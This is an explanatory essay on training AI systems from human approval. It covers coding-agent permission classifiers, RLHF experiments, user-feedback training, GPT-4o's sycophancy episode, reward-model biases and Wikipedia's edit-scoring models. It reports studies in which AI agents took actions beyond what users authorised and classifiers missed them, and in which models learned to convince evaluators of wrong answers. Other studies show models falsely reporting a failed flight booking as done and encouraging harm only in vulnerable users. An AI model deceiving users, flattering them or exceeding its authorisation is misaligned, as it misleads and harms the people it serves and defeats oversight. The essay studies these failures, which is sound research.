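A company could train a model on the testers' decisions and have it approve whatever most of them would approve. Since the testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, the model would learn to approve commands of that kind every time, including the 143 that the testers caught.

A stricter threshold might help at first. If users approve 97% of all prompts and 83% of dangerous ones early in a session, a model that blocks anything with a predicted approval below 90% could separate dangerous commands from the rest. After 50 prompts, people approve about 95% of dangerous commands, so the same threshold would let them through. This is a rough comparison, because the 97% comes from ordinary users and the figures for dangerous commands come from paid testers. If the training data didn't record how far into the session users made each decision,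 the model would learn an average of alert and tired decisions.

Refusals are also an unreliable sign of danger. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 prompts are for dangerous commands, and that users refuse 300 of the 10,000. If users catch dangerous commands at the same rate as the testers, only one or two of the 300 refusals will involve a dangerous command. The rest will happen for other reasons, such as clumsy commands or users changing their minds, and a model trained on the refusals will mostly learn to predict those.

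Some systems already use approval rates to decide how often a coding agent checks in. In the research system described in *Hedwig* (2026), when a simulated user approved 95% of requests, the system inferred a preference for fewer check-ins and skipped a checkpoint for low-risk plans. It still stopped for signs of danger, such as changes to security-sensitive files, regardless of the user's approval record. Without that exception, a user who had started approving prompts without reading them would get less protection.

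### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, based on the flagged sessions from May and June 2026 that a model had re-graded. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions get flagged. Suppose each mode had ten sessions with serious harm, but the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the number of seriously harmful sessions was the same.

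The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. Anthropic did not assign the modes at random, so people who chose auto mode may have been working on different tasks. In manual mode, broad allow-rules let many commands run without a prompt, so some of the harm in that mode may come from commands that nobody reviewed. The grading model may also share the classifier's weaknesses. If both take vague remarks as requests, the grading model will miss some of the harm that auto mode lets through. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but is much weaker evidence.

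### Consent mistaken for safety

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for auto mode on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user authorised. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions allowed | Data leaks allowed |
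|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. It missed 17% of the 52 dangerous actions in the test, which is only about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the test includes only dangers that somebody noticed. If an agent had emptied a "tmp" folder and nobody had noticed yet, the test would not include it.

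Most of the misses that Anthropic examined happened because the classifier misjudged what the user had consented to, not because it overlooked danger. It read too much into vague requests, and it sometimes treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission for the new one. Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence".

Someone who allowed the last force-push will probably allow the next, so an approval predictor should give earlier approvals a lot of weight. But an earlier approval doesn't make the next force-push any less destructive, and it may not amount to permission. A check on harm or authorisation has to determine what the user agreed to.

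The classifier can stop an overeager action only if it recognises both the danger and the lack of permission. Suppose it recognises the danger 98% of the time, and in those cases recognises the lack of permission 85% of the time. It then stops 0.98 × 0.85, or about 83%, of these actions. Perfect recognition of danger would raise this only to 85%, so most of the possible improvement would come from recognising the lack of permission more often.

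Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It also tried changing the classifier's input. A version given only the agent's commands, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. If a user asks an agent to delete an old branch, for example, this version has no evidence of the request. Adding the agent's messages and the command output made the results on overeager actions worse.

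A direct request from the user seems to strongly affect whether an action is approved. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, found that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when the user's own message asked for it. By August, Anthropic had put sending code or secrets to outsiders in a category that the classifier should never approve, whatever the user says. A rule like this avoids mistakes about consent because consent no longer affects the decision. It also blocks some legitimate requests, so the user has to run those commands personally or leave auto mode.

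### OpenAI's two yardsticks

To measure usability, Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on real requests from OpenAI's staff that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. To measure safety, they tested it on synthetic dangerous cases, because real traffic contains too few. It denied 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of the actions that came from malicious instructions planted in the agent's input.

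The usability figure measures agreement with people's approvals, so it can't show whether those approvals were right. Some of the 0.9% that the reviewer denied may have been dangerous actions that a tired user had let through, and some of the 99.1% it allowed may have been harmful.

This figure depends little on whether the reviewer catches dangerous requests. Suppose users approve 100,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A reviewer that denies 0.9% of the harmless requests and 90% of the dangerous ones will agree with the users 99.0% of the time. If it missed every dangerous request, agreement would rise to 99.1%.

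The synthetic cases avoid this problem because their labels don't come from users' clicks, but researchers have to decide which cases count as dangerous. In a broader set of attacks that included destructive deletions, OpenAI's researchers often judged that the cases the reviewer had allowed weren't serious enough to block. A synthetic set can also omit kinds of danger its designers didn't think of.

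### Why an independent test found 81% misses

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much higher miss rate for auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete branches (separate lines of work on a piece of code). Many were deliberately vague, such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". For each request, they listed the items the agent was allowed to change and placed similar-looking items nearby that it had to leave alone. Auto mode allowed 115 (81.0%) of the 142 actions that affected something off the list.

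Many of those actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows unchecked edits to project files, and in this test some of those files controlled the jobs and services. Of the actions that reached it, 91 were out of bounds, and the classifier allowed 64 of them (70.3%). It also blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

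The rest of the gap between 70.3% and Anthropic's 17% comes largely from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues chose cases from the hardest part of the boundary. They say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. They ran each request once, with a single model, and used another model to label the actions. A person who checked 50 of those labels agreed with 44.

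The two tests also define a miss differently. In the independent test, an action was out of bounds if it touched an item that wasn't on the list, regardless of the damage. Ji and colleagues regard their lists as a mechanical reading of each request. But Yang, Zhou and colleagues (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026) ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and found that 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions broke only rules that neither the request nor any command output had stated. For example, one request asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose files, but the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own.

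The three checks approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-bounds actions, and they were not significantly more likely to block these actions than permitted ones. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which items the agent was allowed to change, and had the checks judge the same actions again.

| | Out-of-bounds actions approved: original request | Out-of-bounds actions approved: limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Permitted actions blocked: limits stated |
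|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(Claude Code had only 24 out-of-bounds actions, and its miss rate on the original requests varied between 42% and 67% when the researchers repeated the test.)

Both types of error fell, whereas moving a threshold usually lowers one and raises the other. When the agents restarted the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-bounds actions in 384 runs. The high miss rates therefore reflect missing instructions more than poor judgment of danger. However, the added sentences came from the answer key, and real users would have to write their own.

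In a separate comparison across nine models, extra information helped only when the request stated the limits. The average miss rate was 58% on the original requests and 59% when the models could also see command output and details such as each item's owner. When the request stated the limits, the same information reduced the miss rate from 9% to 1%. The fact that a file belongs to someone else doesn't settle whether the user may delete it, but a harm predictor should still treat it as a warning because someone else would bear the loss.

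Using a stronger model didn't reliably reduce misses either, although Trębacz and colleagues had found stronger models better at judging both risk and intent. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code counts as a block.

Codex rated authorisation and risk separately, and these ratings show how its check went wrong. On the original requests, it rated 74 of the 84 out-of-bounds actions as authorised and approved them all. When the limits were stated, it gave 76 of the 84 a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of those it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually explaining that the effects were small or reversible. The Codex reviewer treated low risk as a substitute for permission, whereas Anthropic's classifier had treated apparent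 consent as a reason to allow a dangerous action.

### When the user asks for the harmful command

An action can also do harm when the user has clearly authorised it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to update a database with a particular command. The agent proposes exactly that command and auto mode allows it, but the user doesn't know that the project's own script also deletes three tables.

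To study such cases, the researchers built 102 dangerous tasks, each with a safe twin that had the same request and command and differed only in the code the command ran. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no check. A check that reads only the request and the command can't distinguish the twins, so it has to allow both or block both.

The researchers' own system runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records what changes. A model then compares those changes with the user's request, and the system either keeps them or restores the original state. The system reduced harm to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of their safe twins.

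When the same model had to predict the effects instead of observing them, harm fell further, to 3.9%, but the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Its predictions were too uncertain for it to allow many harmless commands. Observing the effects solves this problem only for commands the system can undo, so the researchers cut off network access during the trial run. The model still has to judge whether a change is acceptable, since a user may want to delete the three tables.

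## What do experiments with reward models show?

Mistakes in a reward model can do more damage than mistakes in a permission check, because training against a reward model can steer an AI toward the outputs that people overrate. Several experiments have measured how much this matters, and researchers disagree about the best-known one.

### More convincing, but no more correct

Wen and colleagues tested language models on two tasks. They distinguished whether an answer is correct from how a person rates it and how training rewards it. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the correct answers came from people who had read the stories without a time limit. In the second, a model wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed every test in a benchmark.

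The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models, and the other on people's judgments of arguments in this task. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Evaluators typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated this by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

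Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer, with access to the story, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run.

| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
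| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only the items that the models got wrong both before and after training. Random guessing on the two-answer questions would be wrong half the time, so evaluators judging the model trained on the task-specific reward did worse than chance.

They were also more confident in their mistakes. On the questions, they more often marked a wrong answer as correct with 100% confidence. On the programs, they more often chose 75%, presumably because they knew the problems were hard. The payment scheme discouraged them from answering "unsure", so these confidence figures aren't true probabilities.

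The results came from changes in the models' outputs rather than from careless evaluation. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's (558 seconds against 540). Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's evidence was more relevant and its arguments were more consistent. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The earlier model's program was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and its error was easy to find.

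The programming reward predicted approval well by ordinary standards. Its correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one evaluator and another. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts, so it predicted them less well than the reward did.

The researchers also trained models directly on true correctness. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the persuasion, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

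### The missing story

A later examination of the code found a serious problem with the question-answering experiments. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), the researchers say they were trying to build on the paper when they noticed that their trained models answered about 98% of questions with the same letter. Even the original starting model answered "B" in 88.5% of cases.

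They found that the software cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the model. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to settle the question. It didn't in 86–88% of cases. If a model knows the answer to 13% of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is

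0.13 + 0.87 × 0.5 = 0.565,

or about 57%. The original model started at about 52%, so it had little room to become more correct.

The reward models were at a greater disadvantage because their input did not include the story. They received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could not check quotations or claims about the plot and could only reward arguments that sounded right.

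Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the story to both models, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy and reward now rose together during training, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original setup, the reward had risen while accuracy stayed at around 50%.

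They had changed several things at once, so they ran another test that removed the story again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that the story was necessary for learning the right answers. But the reward hacking did not return. This counts against their claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for it, since the new model or the new prompt must have helped prevent it.

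Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow, because they count a run as hacking only if reward rises and accuracy falls. A run in which reward rises and accuracy stays near chance would not qualify, although that is much closer to what Wen and colleagues reported.

### What survives the criticism

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, the experiment with the task-specific reward model, or the programming experiment. Each run with full stories took eight high-end processors about three days, and they had a small academic budget. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem, because it didn't receive the story either.

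The programming experiment has a milder version of the fault. The software truncated roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have rewarded dense code, which is harder for people to read, but nobody has tested whether it did.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because people checking an AI's work often can't read everything and human judges in an earlier study did not have the full story. The critics answer that those judges had other aids, and that the paper never mentions the restriction. In the experiment itself, the evaluators whose approval the reward was supposed to predict could see the story for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than they did.

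The critics give no reason to doubt the evaluators' verdicts, so the human results still show that these particular models' wrong answers became more convincing to people. But the question-answering results are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers would normally let both models read the text. They are better evidence about overseers that lack the relevant facts. For example, if a reviewer sees that a folder is named "tmp" but not who uses it, an approval predictor with the same information can only reward what sounds plausible.

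The repaired experiment is encouraging by the same logic, because a reward model trained on general human preferences raised accuracy by 23 points once it could compare the argument with the story. But the experiment used small models that are now old, in a single setting with a definite right answer, so it doesn't show that more information would help as much elsewhere.

The critics agree that, in theory, training on human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and they think this incentive has already had effects in practice. But they distinguish between feedback from paid annotators and feedback from users. One of the critics, Micah Carroll, had earlier studied feedback from users.

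### Learning which users to mislead

AI companies get ratings from users almost for free, for example through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A model usually knows nothing about the annotators who rate its responses, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. When a user gives the rating, the model has been talking to that person, whose messages may reveal that they are lonely, trusting or eager for agreement.

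In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. They collected conversations, trained on the ratings, and repeated the process with the updated model. They began with a version of Llama 3 that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests.

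In one setting, a user asks the model to book a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give bad ratings when the model admits the error, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talk about temptations such as drugs or violence and give good ratings when the model encourages them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

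Few real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users vulnerable in this way and described the others as independent people who preferred sound advice. The model learned to tell the two groups apart and encouraged harmful behaviour only in the vulnerable users.

Suppose, using invented figures, that vulnerable users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 40% of the time, while everyone else approves of encouragement 10% of the time and of sound advice 80% of the time. A model then gets the most approval by encouraging vulnerable users and giving everyone else sound advice.

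| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 79.2% |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 80.2% |

The last policy gains only one percentage point overall, which a developer could easily mistake for noise or a small improvement. But it gains 50 points in conversations with vulnerable users, so each of those conversations provides a strong training signal.

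Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues ran their models through public benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, and the scores often did not change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's. A test can reveal targeted behaviour only if it includes the kind of user the model targets.

Two obvious remedies also failed to solve the problem. Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. The researchers then tried having another AI model remove conversations with harmful replies before training. This often helped, and it stopped the lies about flights. But the booking model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New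 York in such weather. The filter often missed this because each reply looked harmless on its own.

When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so it doesn't prove that the model intended to manipulate. But it does suggest that asking a model to explain itself would be a poor check.

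The experiments show that if a small number of users reward bad behaviour, a model can learn to identify them during training. They can't show how many real users would behave this way or how strongly they would reward it, because all the users were simulated and the researchers told them to reward bad behaviour.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Something similar happened with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

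The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because the update also included changes to the model's use of memory and its training data, we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed on their own.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process specifically measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

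The trial with users was very unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured approval, through thumbs-up ratings, choices between two answers and how much people used the model. If training has made a model better at winning approval, its flattery will look like an improvement on these measures.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is closer to rating advice in hindsight. But a user who is still pleased months later may have been wrong all along, and the advice may have harmed someone else.

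### People rate flattery highly

Experiments with real people confirm that they can prefer answers that serve them badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

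The Decoder reported one example in which someone asked whether it had been all right to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home if there are no bins. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins.

The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

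| | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone of the reply | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated author | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

These figures compare people who received flattering replies with people who received critical ones. The flattered group also rated the replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the two experiments that compared AI replies by tone or in live chat, they were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would therefore select for replies that made people less willing to apologise.

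Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the imagined disputes. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't protect them from its influence. Some described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair".

The experiments measured intentions and letters, not what happened to people's relationships. In the live chats, nobody had independently established who was at fault, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may have been right. The researchers also had no neutral replies for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral answers as agreement. The difference could therefore come partly from criticism making people more willing to apologise, as well as from flattery making them less willing.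 Either way, the higher-rated replies left people less willing to make amends than the lower-rated ones did.

The other party in the dispute has no say in these ratings. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view. As in the case of the team whose results are in the "tmp" folder, the harm isn't limited to the person who approves.

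### What raises a reward model's score

Flattery can make a bad answer look good. Wen and colleagues cite earlier evidence, including *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard* (2023) by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, that people also approve flawed answers because they are long or sound assertive. More recent work has looked for the same weaknesses in reward models.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, including the one that then led a major benchmark. They used questions with known answers and changed one feature at a time.

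To test for flattery, researchers kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a suggestion from the user. An ideal reward model would still score the correct answer highest, whether the user suggested that answer or a wrong one.

| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer | Favours the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
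| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 63% | 60% |

Each reward model had picked the correct answer before the user suggested one, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the results in the middle column. The DeBERTa model favors the user's suggestion about 60% of the time whether it is right or wrong, so the suggestion may be adding noise to the model's choices as much as biasing them towards agreement. The AllenAI model shows a clearer bias towards agreement, since it accepts almost all correct suggestions and most wrong ones.

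The researchers tested for overconfidence by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When the correct answer began this way, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a confident wrong answer above a hesitant wrong one more often than the reverse, although honestly expressing doubt is more useful when the answer is wrong. A coding agent trained on such scores might learn to report that a folder "is unused" when it should say that it couldn't find out.

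Length had a less predictable effect. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model expand them to about 477 words without changing the answer. The DeBERTa model favoured the longer versions. The developers of several newer models had tried to remove that preference, but their corrections produced a bias towards shorter solutions. These models sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

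The models also gave different scores to the same answer depending on its position in a list. Their scores correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models, at about 0.1 on average but 0.2 to 0.4 for some of them. So a language model might gain a little reward just for writing in a familiar style.

Like the measurements by Shapira and colleagues, these tests can't show whether a bias came from annotators, AI-generated data or the underlying language model.

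### Removing a bias from the inside

Some of these biases are fairly easy to reduce. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, *h*, and calculates the score from that list. Fein and colleagues collected pairs of answers that differed only in, say, whether they expressed doubt. They then:

1. averaged *h* over the doubtful answers and, separately, over the direct ones;
2. subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length one, which gives a direction *p* that roughly represents doubt;
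3. removed that direction from every new answer before calculating its score, by replacing *h* with *h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*.

Here *p* · *h* measures how far an answer points in the direction of doubt, so the subtraction leaves the score with much less information about doubt. The method reduced the penalty for doubt in all five models. The same approach also reduced the effects of length, and it reduced the effects of position in three models.

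Attempts to reduce flattery in reward models did not work, because any change that made a model less likely to agree with users who were wrong also made it less likely to agree with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. Agreement with the user seems to be mixed up with signals that the model needs to judge quality. We would expect this if users are usually right, because agreement with them is then usually a useful clue.

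### Why accuracy on held-out preferences misses all this

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons kept out of its training data, and count how often it picks the answer people chose. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Nathan Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". The developers want a good language model, but the test measures how well the reward model classifies preferences, and those preferences are only a guide to what is good.

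The held-out choices also come from annotators with the same weaknesses, so a model that copies their mistakes can score higher on the test than one that is right, as in the earlier example with 1,000 items.

Such a flaw looks small if few of the comparisons involve it, but optimisation can make it much more common. Suppose that a language model gives a confident wrong answer 4% of the time, and that the developers generate 64 answers to each question and keep the one with the highest reward. If the reward model scores confident wrong answers above everything else, the chance that it will have at least one to choose is

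1 − 0.96⁶⁴ ≈ 0.93.

The selected answer is then wrong and confident 93% of the time, although the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences hasn't changed. Real reward models are less extreme. When Fein and colleagues removed the length bias and chose among 64 solutions to math problems, the share of correct choices rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Held-out comparisons also predate the language model's training against the reward model, so they can't include the tangled programs or well-crafted false arguments that the language model starts to produce only after that training. A reward model may therefore do well on held-out comparisons and badly on the answers it later scores.

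Even a benchmark with more careful labels may reveal little about a reward model's biases. On RewardBench 2, which covers safety, reasoning and conversation, the five models averaged 70.1% before Fein and colleagues removed any biases and between 69.3% and 70.1% afterwards. They report this as a good result because removing the biases barely reduced accuracy. But developers who looked only at the score couldn't have told the biased models from the repaired ones.

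The researchers found the biases because they had answer keys and could change one feature while holding the rest fixed. That is much harder for personal advice, where there is seldom an answer key and a user's approval may be the only label anyone collects.

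## What does content moderation show?

Developers have for years trained models on moderators' decisions about what can stay on websites. This experience helps to separate three questions: whether a moderator would remove something, whether it breaks a rule, and whether it does harm. If a newcomer adds a true sentence to a Wikipedia article without giving a source, an experienced editor may remove it, although it would have misled nobody. A false date of death with a respectable-looking footnote breaks Wikipedia's rules and misleads readers, but it may stay up for years because nobody checks the footnote.

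Wikipedia is a good place to study these differences because its editors work in public. Anyone can see whether somebody later reverted an edit, restoring the earlier version of the page. Wikipedia's developers have also built one model that predicts reverts and another that predicts damage.

### Two models of a bad edit

On Wikipedia, volunteers called patrollers check new edits for vandalism and mistakes. Halfaker and Geiger (2020) estimate in *ORES* that checking all 290,000 daily edits to Wikipedia's language editions, at ten a minute, would take 483 hours of work a day. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that operates Wikipedia's servers, ran a scoring service called ORES that let patrollers start with the most suspicious edits.

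The simpler of its two models, called "reverted", predicted whether somebody would undo an edit. Developers could train it on a wiki's history without asking anyone for labels, by assuming that editors revert most damaging edits and leave the rest alone. They trained the other model, "damaging", on a sample of edits that volunteers had labeled as damaging or not. The volunteers also labeled whether each edit seemed to be made in good faith, because patrollers wanted to respond differently to vandals and to confused newcomers.

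Wikimedia's *ORES* documentation treats the first model as a stopgap, because editors revert many edits for reasons other than damage or vandalism. In an "edit war", for example, people repeatedly undo each other's changes. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) reports that about half of the edits reverted in these wars are good-faith attempts to remove vandalism.

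The "reverted" model predicts approval, because it was trained on what busy editors did. The "damaging" model is closer to a predictor of considered approval, since volunteers had to think about damage specifically. But it was still trained on their opinions, not on measurements of whether any reader had been misled, and the false date of death could have fooled the volunteers too.

The damage model saved a lot of work even though most of its warnings were wrong. With one setting for English Wikipedia, patrollers could skip 88% of edits and still see 75% of the damaging ones, but only about a fifth of the edits they saw were damaging. Patrollers sometimes found out why the model raised false alarms. On Italian Wikipedia, they collected the false alarms and sorted them by type, and one group was corrections to the verb "to have". The model was counting "ha" as laughter, a common sign of vandalism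 in English, but in Italian "ha" means "has". The developers removed it from the model's word list, and the model improved.

### Who made the edit

People can edit most Wikipedias without an account. Halfaker and Geiger's team knew that volunteers might judge these unregistered editors harshly, so the labelling tool didn't show who had made an edit. But the model's inputs did include information about the editor. Unregistered editors do more damage on average, so a model trained to minimise errors will rate an edit as more likely to be damaging if the editor has no account, even when the edit itself is fine.

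The choice of training data may have made this worse. Volunteers labeled only some of the edits. The developers also included edits by established editors, which they assumed were not damaging, as TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker explain in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (2021). A model trained on such data can learn to treat experienced editors' edits as safe without learning anything about their content.

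Complaints about bias began shortly after ORES launched. Halfaker and Geiger investigated by rescoring the same edits, changing only the information about the editor. Their original classifier, a linear support vector machine, flagged nearly all the edits as damaging when they appeared to come from unregistered editors. A newer type of classifier, which combines many small decision trees, could still tell good edits from bad ones, so they switched to it. In one example, the newer classifier estimated a 6.1% probability of damage when the editor was registered and 8.8% when the editor was not.

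The switch reduced the bias but did not remove it. TeBlunthuis and colleagues later compared the model's predictions with volunteers' labels and still found bias against unregistered editors. In Wikimedia's *Disproportionate number of anonymous users in likely damaging results on rowiki*, a Romanian Wikipedia user reported that only 6 of 502 edits marked "likely damaging" came from logged-in users. Patrollers checking those edits would be reviewing almost entirely unregistered editors' work, though the count doesn't prove bias, since unregistered editors may have made most of the damaging edits.

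The developers also tested models without information about the editor. The English damage model ranked a random damaging edit above a random harmless one 82% of the time, compared with 90% when it had that information. Protecting newcomers from suspicion would therefore have meant missing more vandalism or checking more edits.

### Why Wikimedia went back to predicting reverts

Judging damage directly takes a lot of work. Halfaker and Geiger say that some models need tens of thousands of labels, and each language edition needs volunteers who can read it. Small Wikipedias have few volunteers to spare, but every Wikipedia has a record of reverts.

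Wikimedia's newer models therefore predict reverts again. Wikimedia's *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk*, a draft description of one of them, explains that separate models for each language were hard to maintain and left out smaller editions. It also says that the new model looks for edits that might be reverted, whether or not the editor meant well. The developers knew the weakness of this target and accepted it so that they could cover more language editions.

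Trokhymovych and colleagues built a related model that uses the text of the edit. They trained it on six months of edits from 2022 in 47 languages (ORES covered 28) and tested it on edits from the following week. The table shows how often each model ranked a random reverted edit above a random unreverted one. The last column is the share of unregistered editors' edits that the model flagged, divided by the same share for registered editors.

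| Model | Ranking accuracy, all editors | Ranking accuracy, unregistered editors | Flagging ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect every unregistered editor | 0.75 | 0.50 | – |
| ORES | 0.84 | 0.70 | 20.02 |
| New model, no information about the editor | 0.84 | 0.78 | 3.08 |
| New model, with information about the editor | 0.88 | 0.79 | 9.54 |

Predicting that every edit made without an account will be reverted gets a score of 0.75, so who made the edit accounts for much of what helps predict a revert. Whether the editor had an account was also the most influential input to the full model. Without that input, the model did as well as ORES overall and much better on unregistered editors, but the researchers preferred the full model because it was the most accurate.

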